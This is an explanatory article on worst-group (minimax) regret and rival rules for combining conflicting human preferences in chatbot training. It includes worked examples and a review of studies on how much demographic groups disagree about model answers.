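# Worst-group regret as a rule for combining conflicting human preferences in AI training

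## What is worst-group regret?

Worst-group regret measures how badly a single AI model serves the group of people it suits least. Each group's regret is how much it loses by getting that model instead of the one that would have suited it best, and the worst-group regret is the largest of these losses. A developer who follows the minimax-regret rule picks the model with the smallest worst-group regret.

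Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people disagree. Some want a blunt reply to a question about a symptom or a tax bill, and others want every caveat. One model has to serve them all, so training has to combine their judgements, and the rule is one way to do that. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that standard methods treat the people judging as interchangeable, and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When the disagreement is real, fitting one score to everybody decides whose preferences win, even if nobody thought of it as a choice.

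### From choices to a trained model

The raw material is preference data. An annotator, meaning a person whose judgements go into training, reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Developers suppose that a reward lies behind such choices: a number standing for how good an answer is for that person. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing answer y over answer y′ depends only on the difference in their rewards:

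P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. Adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change these percentages, so choices can be used to infer differences in reward but not its absolute level.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model, a network that predicts a score for any answer, to the preference data. The second step trains the chatbot to score well. Here the chatbot is a policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a policy that chases a high score too hard ends up exploiting them, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model, which is the model as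 it stood before preference training. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's answers of log(policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability). It is zero when the two models agree. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the policy always gives the same one, it is log 2, about 0.69. The constant β sets the price of drift.

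Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same policy without a separate reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of these methods, gives the derivation. For any fixed reward r, the exact probability of each answer under the best penalised policy is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(policy's probability ÷ reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore write the Bradley–Terry probability using the policy's probabilities instead of rewards, and adjust the policy until it predicts the annotators' choices.

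### Regret and the rule that minimises it

Now suppose the annotators fall into groups, numbered k = 1 to K. (They might be the residents of different countries, or clusters of people who tend to choose alike.) Write u_k(π) for the average reward that group k gets from policy π, over all the prompts and all the answers π might give. Write π_k* for the policy that would be best for group k if nobody else had to use it. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, define the regret of group k as

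R_k(π) = u_k(π_k*) − u_k(π)

Worst-group regret is max_k R_k(π), and the minimax-regret rule picks the π that minimizes it. Because u_k is an average over prompts, a group can lose badly on one topic and still have a small regret if the model serves it well on the rest. Regret is a difference in reward over the same prompts, so the prompt-only term from the DPO formula cancels here too. Chidambaram and colleagues can therefore compute regret from the policies' probabilities without a reward model.

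Two rival rules start from the same rewards. Averaging picks the policy with the highest mean reward over people, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Maximin reward picks the policy whose worst-off group has the highest reward. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training of the maximin kind in 2024, and Chidambaram and colleagues offer regret as a different standard of fairness. (Nash welfare, the product of the groups' gains over a baseline, is yet another candidate.)

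The penalty for drift complicates the definition a little. Chidambaram and colleagues take π_k* to be the policy that maximises the group's reward minus the penalty. A policy that strays further from the reference model may give the group more raw reward than π_k* does, in which case the group's regret is negative. They count negative regret as zero and minimise the largest regret plus the same penalty. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set a hard limit on drift instead. Their benchmark for each group is the most reward that any fixed distribution of answers within the limit could give it, so a model that treats all users alike can never beat the benchmark. They also divide the benchmark by the group's reward instead of subtracting the reward from it, so a group that gets half of its attainable reward has a "distortion" of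 2.

The idea comes from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. The American statistician Leonard Savage put it forward in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). His rule measures how far each act falls short of the best act for each possible state of the world, then chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. In AI training, groups of people take the place of the unknown states.

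Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), describes a partial precursor, a "group minimax rule" for people who must act together, such as a jury. The rule measures each member's loss relative to the act that member thinks best. Savage's jurors all want the same things and differ only in how probable they think various events are, whereas two groups of annotators may agree on every fact and still want different answers. Savage preferred the word "loss" to "regret", which he thought was too emotional and suggested that people find out what they missed, which the definition does not require.

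*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) applies the rule to models that have to work on several kinds of data. In one of its constructions, which has one noise-free data source and one noisy one, choosing the model with the smallest worst-case error leaves a worst-case regret of 0.21, while choosing by regret reduces it to 0.03. The error-based rule gives priority to the noisy source, where much of the error cannot be removed by any model. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the subtraction as removing each source's intrinsic difficulty, which makes the remainders easier to compare.

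### A worked example

In this example, a prompt has three possible answers: x is short and blunt, z is long and cautious, and y is in between. Group A, 70% of people, likes bluntness, and group B, the other 30%, likes caution. The example ignores the drift penalty. A's best answer is x, which it values at 20, and B's best is z, which it values at 6. Each regret below is how far a group falls short of its own best value.

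| Answer | A's reward | B's reward | Average over people | Lowest reward | A's regret | B's regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | 2 | 14.6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| y | 17 | 4 | 13.1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| z | 13 | 6 | 10.9 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The three rules pick three different answers. Averaging picks x, which has the highest mean reward, 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 2 = 14.6. Maximin reward picks z, B's favourite, because B has the lower reward whichever answer the model gives. It does so even though B gains only two points from moving from y to z, while A loses four. Minimax regret picks y, where neither group's regret exceeds 3.

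Group sizes affect only the column of averages. Averaging picks x as long as A is more than 40% of the population, but minimax regret picks y whether A is 99% of people or 1%. Savage noticed that his group rule also gives an opinion the same influence however many members hold it, and he called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic".

A language model doesn't have to commit to one answer, because a policy is a distribution and can give x to some users and y to others at random. (Savage's illustration is a pair of walkers who disagree about which branch of a fork leads home, and toss a coin.) Let the model give x with probability p and y with probability 1 − p. Then:

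- A's reward is 20p + 17(1 − p) = 17 + 3p, so A's regret is 20 − (17 + 3p) = 3 − 3p.
- B's reward is 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p, so B's regret is 6 − (4 − 2p) = 2 + 2p.

As p rises, A's regret falls and B's grows. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at 3 − 3p = 2 + 2p, which gives p = 1/5. With 20% x and 80% y, both groups have a regret of 2.4. Always answering y would give A a regret of 3 and B a regret of 2, so the mix lowers A's regret by raising B's. Savage observed that the rule equalises losses in this way in many problems, and thought that this might make the result seem fair. The 2.4 is an average, since a member of B who gets x loses 4 and one who gets y loses 2.

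No mixture of x, y and z has a lower worst-group regret than the 20/80 mixture. To see why, weight A's regret by 0.4 and B's by 0.6. Answer x then scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, y scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, and z scores 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so every mixture scores at least 2.4. The larger of two regrets is never below their weighted average, so every mixture's worst-group regret is also at least 2.4. The same weights describe a population of 40% A and 60% B, in which B has twice its real share. In that population, x and y would tie for the lowest average regret, so the minimax-regret policy would also minimize average regret.

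Randomising doesn't change what the other two rules choose here. A mixture's average reward can't exceed the highest average reward among its options, so averaging still picks x. Maximin reward still picks z because B remains the worse-off group under every mixture.

Comparing A's 3 with B's 2 assumes that a point of reward is worth the same in both groups. The Bradley–Terry model puts both groups on a common scale, where a three-point lead means that people choose the higher-reward answer about 95% of the time. This scale measures how consistently people choose, and using it to measure how much they care requires a further assumption. That assumption looks weakest for people who are very consistent. Brodkey and colleagues note that comparisons lose all information about intensity in the limit where everyone always picks the answer they prefer, because a mild preference and a passionate one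 produce identical data.

### Other uses of the word

In online learning, where a system acts in repeated rounds and learns from the results, regret usually means the total the system has lost by not acting optimally from the start. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026) uses a version for groups. It compares the system's recommendations with the best fixed list for a group and adds up the group's shortfall over the rounds in which one of its members appears. The system meets the standard if the average shortfall per round goes to zero or below as the rounds accumulate. The average can be negative because the system may show different lists to different members of the group and so do better than any fixed list.

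The 2.4 loss in the example is different because it remains even when the developer knows every reward exactly. A and B want different things from one policy, so more data won't remove the loss. Zhang and colleagues use "excess risk" for what Agarwal and Zhang called regret, to avoid confusion with the online-learning sense of the word.

Regret also appears in a theory of how a person makes a single choice. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that someone comparing two unfinished lines of reasoning imagines how each would continue and judges how far each falls short of the best that could have been done from there. Their training method, regret-based preference optimisation (RePO), therefore replaces reward with negative regret in the choice formula. RePO doesn't specify how to combine the preferences of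 annotators who disagree, so a developer could run it on everyone's pooled choices without measuring how any one group fares.

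## How much do groups disagree about model answers?

Real groups differ less neatly than groups A and B in the worked example, which were designed to have opposite favourites. Average preferences differ between real groups, most clearly by age, but far more of the disagreement is between individuals in the same group. A person's demographic profile is also a poor predictor of which answer they will choose.

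Each of those findings needs its own measure. Suppose two equally large groups choose between a blunt answer and a cautious one on two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A choosing the blunt answer | 60% | 80% |
| Group B choosing the blunt answer | 40% | 60% |
| Gap between the groups | 20 points | 20 points |
| Share of variation that group explains | 4% | 5% |
| Correct guesses without knowing the group | 50% | 70% |
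| Correct guesses knowing the group | 60% | 70% |

The share of variation that lies between the groups is the variance of the two group averages divided by the variance of all the choices, counting each blunt choice as 1 and each cautious choice as 0. On prompt 1 that is 0.01 ÷ 0.25, or 4%, so even a 20-point gap leaves about 96% of the variation inside the groups. Knowing someone's group helps predict their choice only on prompt 1, because on prompt 2 the blunt answer is the best guess for everyone.

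Prompt 2 also contains no conflict for the minimax-regret rule to resolve. If each group's pooled choices represent its preferences, both groups prefer the blunt answer, so a model that always gives it has zero regret for both.

### Do group averages differ?

The best-known evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The 21 models date from 2023, so their ranking is outdated, but how it changed with the sample is still of interest. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. Llama 7B dropped seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B gained seven in Africa.

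Some of that movement is probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the order of the top ten models varied greatly between samples. The groups also asked about different topics. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older participants asked more about elections and travel. A model that is good at travel advice could therefore rank higher among older people even if everyone had the same tastes.

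*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a much larger study of newer models, had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two unnamed models side by side and pick the better one. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow work at Prolific, which recruits participants for research. Across 28 models, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places when people were grouped by age, 1.5 by political affiliation and 1.3 by ethnicity. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

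The age effect looks real. Petrova and colleagues collected similar numbers of comparisons from every group, so chance probably accounts for no more than the 1.3 places they found for ethnicity. The effect's importance is less clear, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and a tiny change in preference can move a model several places among near-equals. Participants also chose their own topics, as in PRISM.

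Ratings of fixed texts avoid the topic problem, although most such studies use texts written by people, not models. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) uses 1,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how offensive Reddit comments are. Men's ratings averaged 1.77 and women's 1.58. Ratings also varied with education and, most of all, with age. All three differences were statistically significant, though the tests treat every rating as independent and one annotator may have supplied several.

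Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found only small differences between demographic groups. They wrote 2,262 short dilemmas of the kind people bring to a chatbot, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Each dilemma offers two actions, one of which shows a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Ten raters per dilemma, from a pool of 550, picked the action they thought preferable. The rates at which men and women picked the trait-showing action differed by no more than two percentage points on any of the four traits. Raters from England and the US were within four points of each other. The widest gap between age groups was six points, on empathy, where 18-to-34-year-olds picked the empathetic action 47% of the time and 45-to-54-year-olds picked it 41% of the time.

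This is good evidence against broad leanings, such as one sex favouring assertive advice in general. It is weaker evidence against conflict on particular dilemmas, because the rates combine all the dilemmas. If younger raters wanted empathy towards a flatmate and firmness towards a parent, and older raters wanted the reverse, the two groups would have the same overall rate despite disagreeing about every case. Most raters also lived in just two countries.

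Older work compared models' answers to survey questions with people's answers. OpinionQA (Santurkar et al., 2023) did this for US groups using American surveys, and GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus et al., 2023), which later training experiments reuse, did it across countries. Both found that models resembled some groups more than others. This is indirect evidence about which answers people want from a model, since someone with firm views on immigration may still want a chatbot to set out both sides.

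Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, applied OpinionQA's similarity score to people's ratings of texts. The score is lower when more of one group's ratings have to move, or move further along the scale, to match another distribution. In one of their examples, four men rated a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both averages are 2.5, so comparing them would miss the difference, but the similarity score is only 0.75 out of 1. With four people in each group, the difference may be due to chance.

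Occhipinti and colleagues found that 23 open-weight models matched White annotators better than Black annotators, by an average of 0.089 for raw models and 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions. The smaller figure is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale. The gap between men and women was below 0.01. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports even more reassuring results. The models' probability of agreeing with a demographic group ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55, and the models did not consistently favor any group.

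### How much of the variation does group membership explain?

A small gap between group averages explains very little of the variance in ratings. For example, men and women differ by 0.19 points on offensiveness. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, which is plausible for such a scale, and the groups are of equal size, gender explains (0.19 ÷ 2)² = 0.009 of the variance, or just under 1%. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) cite one earlier study in which differences between individual annotators often exceeded those between demographic groups, and another in which the difficulty of the text and the annotator's general sensitivity explained more than demographics did.

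Safety ratings show the same pattern with far more people per item. In the DICES dataset (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023), 123 people rated each of 350 conversations for safety. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports an agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so raters often disagreed about what was safe. Demographics did little to predict how they rated, and Xu and colleagues suspect that judgements of harm are too complicated to correlate with a few traits.

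The same analysis found stronger demographic effects elsewhere. In a regression predicting ratings from traits, the largest coefficient was 0.56 for safety (race), 1.35 for offensiveness (age) and 2.06 for toxicity (age). These coefficients aren't directly comparable, because DICES uses a three-way scale and the offensiveness ratings use a five-point one. The largest coefficient may also belong to a small category of people, in which case it could explain very little of the total variation.

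*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. Two answers represented opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer. In all five countries, people's scores centred near the balanced position and spread in every direction from it, so each country contains a substantial number of people who want opposite kinds of answers.

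Some of the spread must be noise, because each score is based on few choices. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the two value dimensions the study reports, or roughly seven per dimension. If a person chose at random among the three prepared answers on seven prompts, their score would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plotted spread is therefore an upper limit on how much people's lasting preferences differ.

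PRISM gives another sign of how much individuals disagree. The model that US participants chose most often still won only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. That is well above the 25% that chance would give, and it leaves a majority who preferred something else on each occasion. But the majority doesn't have to belong to any recognisable group. (Latent groups, which a developer infers from the choices themselves, might capture more of the variation than recorded traits do.)

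### Does knowing the group help to predict a choice?

Many researchers have tested this with demographic prompting, in which they tell a language model to judge a text as, say, a 60-year-old woman with a college degree would, and compare its judgement with real people's. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tried every combination of traits on five tasks with five small open models. On toxicity, four of the five models improved. The best result came from Mistral 7B, whose agreement with annotators rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave LGBTQ status and political affiliation (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered one model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

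Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that one to three traits work best and that a full profile hurts. The second claim is sounder than the first. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight available traits but only one way to use all eight, so the best three-trait prompt has far more chances to score well by luck.

Averages over everyone can also hide who benefits. Occhipinti and colleagues found that adding a profile made little difference overall to instruction-tuned models' predictions, but it moved them closer to majority groups' real ratings and further from those of minority groups. This effect was strongest for offensiveness, where naming two traits at once made the harm worse. Larger models had the same problem.

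Newer commercial models haven't solved this problem either. Mehrotra and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to rate offensiveness as a member of each age group, then checked whether the resulting confidence interval contained the group's real average. It did in 13% of cases, and never for people aged 35 to 49. Showing the model a few rated examples, with no profile, raised the figure to 53%. GPT-5.2 seems to have needed information about how people use the scale at least as much as information about their age.

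Failures like these may occur because traits carry little information about people's judgements, or because models associate the traits with the wrong judgements. Training a model on real ratings is a fairer test of whether traits are informative. Xu and colleagues built such a model, which receives each annotator's identity and demographics, and it outperformed the models they compared it with on the toxicity ratings in every demographic group. But much of the gain may come from the annotator's identity. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which people's past ratings, or their stated values, predicted their judgements better than demographic labels did.

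The most direct test concerns chatbots themselves. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the PRISM participants in September 2025. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which:

- a generic model;
- a model that the researchers had trained with DPO on everybody's pooled PRISM ratings;
- a personalised model, which also learned a numerical profile of each participant from that person's own ratings;
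- a model whose prompt described the participant, either by demographics alone or with a summary of past preferences.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the generic one and the personalised model 5.8 points above it. Most of the benefit came from training on a varied population, and only 1.5 points came from tailoring the model to the individual. Models given a description of the participant in the prompt averaged 3.6 points below the generic model. Those given a demographic description averaged 52 and those given a fuller summary averaged 59, compared with 65 for the personalised model. Much of the prompted models' deficit came from their shorter answers, which people liked less regardless of content.

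The 1.5 points don't capture all individual disagreement, because there was little data for learning each person's tastes. The typical PRISM participant had supplied only about 19 comparisons, two years earlier, between answers of around 50 words.

### When is a split vote a conflict of values?

People's judgements are inconsistent. PRISM-X participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in the same trial, and their top-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. Two people with identical tastes would therefore often appear to disagree, and a developer with one judgement from each cannot tell whether their tastes differ.

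Repeated judgements help to separate the two, and so does having many people judge the same item. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their survey, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators and includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. With that many judgements, a researcher can check whether members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. Randomly formed groups of the same size can serve as a control. If they differ as much as the real groups do, the difference between the real groups is noise.

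Ambiguous prompts produce another kind of false conflict. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. A person may date it to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Annotators who choose different dates are answering different questions. An answer that explains both dates would satisfy nearly all of them, so no rule for trading off their interests is needed.

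Forcing people to choose can also make those who like both answers appear to disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each pair of answers to open-ended requests, and the votes often split widely because both answers were good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 13–12 split means that the two answers have almost equal rewards, so people who get their second choice lose almost nothing. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, which allowed ties, people declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when they picked an overall winner.

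Chua and colleagues let people accept as many answers as they liked. Three Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts on local and value-laden topics, and on 79% of the prompts at least two answers won majority approval. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The 79% figure therefore doesn't support the researchers' interpretation that several legitimate points of view coexist. The study does show that people are often content with several answers, which a single forced choice would conceal.

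Preference data can also hide a real conflict, because annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown, and models tend to write similar ones. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values. When they instead asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%.

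They then tested what training could learn from each kind of data. To simulate a perfectly consistent annotator, an AI judge always chose the answer to each PRISM prompt that was closer to one set of values, such as traditional ones. Fine-tuning on choices between PRISM's original answers barely changed the model, whose new answers beat its old ones on the value in question about half the time. With the deliberately varied answers, the new ones won 70% to 90% of the time. The judge applied the same values in both cases, but the original answers were too similar for its choices to teach the model much. This is another reason to treat the small benefit of personalisation in PRISM-X as a low estimate.

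### On which prompts would the aggregation rule matter?

Averaging and minimax regret give different results only where groups prefer different answers. Suppose group A prefers answer x to answer y by a reward of a, and group B prefers y to x by b. Averaging (ignoring the drift penalty) gives the same answer every time, so the losing group has a regret of a or b. Minimax regret gives x with probability a ÷ (a + b), and both groups then have a regret of ab ÷ (a + b). For the 60%–40% split on prompt 1, a and b are both about 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry model. The losing group would have a regret of 0.41 under averaging, whichever answer it picked, while both groups would have a regret of 0.20 under minimax regret.

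On ordinary requests, groups rarely seem to have strongly opposed preferences. PRISM participants of all kinds said they wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, and on average rated the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100. Pooled training also helped the PRISM-X participants nearly as much as personal training did. Age differences are the most likely exception, because Magistral Medium ranked much lower among older users. But a drop in rank doesn't measure how much worse off those users would be with that model.

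Contested moral and political questions are different. PRISM participants rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at only 54 on average, with a wide spread. Some groups also have majorities on opposite sides. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 Merdeka Center poll of young Malaysians about legal privileges for Bumiputera, the Malay and indigenous communities. In that poll, 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. If those were choices between two chatbot answers, a would be about 0.99 and b about 0.62. A model that always gave the answer the Malay majority preferred would leave the East Malaysians with a regret of 0.62, and the minimax mixture would reduce the larger regret to 0.38.

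Even there, a choice between two answers probably exaggerates the conflict. In the five-country survey, people's scores clustered around the balanced position, so an answer that sets out both views may be acceptable to most members of both groups. If it is, averaging and worst-group regret may well both select it.

The next clearest disagreement between groups is over offensive language. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a comment mocking women's studies that annotators under 30 rated 5 out of 5 for offensiveness and most of those over 50 rated 1. Age groups could plausibly also disagree about whether a chatbot should repeat or rebuke such a comment. The evidence of group conflict is much weaker for general safety ratings and everyday social advice, although individuals disagree a great deal about both.

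Because regret is averaged over all prompts, the contested ones barely change the average. If a group's regret is 0.62 on 5% of prompts and zero on the rest, its average regret is 0.03. To detect high regret on contested topics, a developer would need to measure those topics separately.

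## What does ordinary preference training do with disagreement?

Ordinary preference training pools everyone's choices and fits one set of rewards to them. When people disagree, the fit ranks each answer by how often it beats the answers it appears beside. This is the Borda rule, an old voting rule that doesn't always pick the same answer as averaging.

The two can part ways in the worked example if the groups are closer in size. Suppose that group A, which likes bluntness, is 45% of people and group B, which likes caution, is the other 55%, with the same rewards as before. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the results are:

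| | x (blunt) | y (middle) | z (cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against x | – | 50.6% | 54.1% |
| Wins against y | 49.4% | – | 49.3% |
| Wins against z | 45.9% | 50.7% | – |
| Average win rate (Borda score) | 47.7% | 50.7% | 51.7% |
| Average reward | 10.1 | 9.85 | 9.15 |

Averaging selects x, but pooled training ranks z first, even though z has the lowest average reward of the three. Moving from x to z lowers the reward by seven points for each member of A and raises it by only four for each member of B.

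### Why a pooled fit follows the Borda rule

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons and lets every answer have whatever score fits best. The fit looks for the scores r that make the observed choices most probable. At the best fit, a small change in any one score brings no improvement, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every answer a, this gives

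average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a over b)

Here b is a rival answer, drawn the same way as the answers in the dataset. P(a over b) is the share of all annotators' choices that go to a, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The right-hand side is a's Borda score. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

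Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO behaves the same way. Relative to the reference model, probability rises most for the answers with the highest Borda scores.

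In the example above, the fitted rewards are about 0.04 for z, 0.02 for y and −0.06 for x, while the real differences within each group range from two to seven points. The fitted rewards are therefore close to what a nearly indifferent population would produce, even though this population is sharply divided.

The Borda rule tends to favour answers that are broadly acceptable. Shirali and colleagues give the example of three equally large groups judging summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values only the medium one, at 1. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward (1.33) than medium ones (1), but the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons, so the Borda rule ranks it first.

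The result also depends on which competing options are in the dataset. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which is about the alternative described below, gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. In pairwise votes, red wins 7 out of 10, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so a pooled fit puts red first although most people's favourite is blue. Without green, which is nobody's favourite, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

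Blue's supporters could also get their way by lying. If they claimed to prefer green to red, red would drop to 4 wins and blue would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

For a chatbot, the rivals an answer is compared with depend largely on which answers happen to be sampled. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. A model that produces many paraphrases of one answer can have a similar effect, because each paraphrase counts as a separate rival. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

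### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Some developers ask several people about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. A three-to-two split is then recorded as a certain win, so every P(a over b) becomes 1 or 0. An answer's average win rate becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority, and ranking answers by this share is called the Copeland rule.

Taking majorities first puts blue on top in the colour example, because blue beats both red and green by three to two. In the table above, it puts y on top, because y beats both x and z with just under 51% of the choices. Three reasonable-looking procedures have now given three different answers for the same population.

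*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when each comparison has one evaluator. This offers limited reassurance, because the majority on each pair is then just that evaluator's preference.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the answers a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b. Then two-thirds of people prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. Each answer wins one comparison and loses one by the same margin, so the Copeland and Borda rules both produce a three-way tie.

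### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

One way to deal with such circles is to choose a probability distribution over answers, called a maximal lottery, instead of a single answer. The margin of a over b is P(a over b) − P(b over a). A distribution p is a maximal lottery if an answer drawn from p has an average margin of at least zero over an answer drawn from any other distribution.

Such a distribution always exists because it is an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game where each player submits a distribution and the payoff is the average margin between their answers. In the three-way circle, the maximal lottery gives each answer a third of the time. When one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always gives that answer.

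Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the same idea to whole policies. It looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where P(π beats π′) is the chance that an annotator prefers π's answer to that of π′. In practice, developers train the policy against versions of itself, with a drift penalty on both sides. The method needs a model of which of two answers people prefer, but it never has to squeeze those preferences into a single score per answer. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) arrives at the same equilibrium as a way to avoid the arbitrary tie-breaking that Copeland winners often require.

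The "Nash" in Nash learning refers to a Nash equilibrium between two policies, in which neither can do better by changing its strategy. Nash welfare, the product of the groups' gains over a baseline, is a separate idea that also comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash learning has no term for any group's gain, and a stable majority can get its preferred answer every time. If A makes up 70% of people, as in the original worked example, x beats each other answer about 70% of the time. Without a drift penalty, Nash learning then always gives x, which leaves B with a regret of 4.

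### Why comparisons can't reveal average reward

Each of these procedures misses the answer with the highest average reward in some populations, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a simple case with two answers, where 70% of people prefer the first by one point and the other 30% prefer the second by M points.

If M is 3, the first answer wins 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 52.6% of comparisons, but the second has the higher average reward, by 0.2 points. If M is 30, the second answer's average reward is 8.3 points higher, but the first still wins 51.2% of comparisons. Making the minority's preference ten times stronger lowers the first answer's win rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

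If everyone in a population prefers the first answer by about 0.1 points, that answer wins 52.6% of comparisons, just as it does in the M = 3 case. The two populations produce identical data, but averaging requires the first answer in this population and the second in the M = 3 case. Any method that uses only the pooled win rates must get at least one of them wrong.

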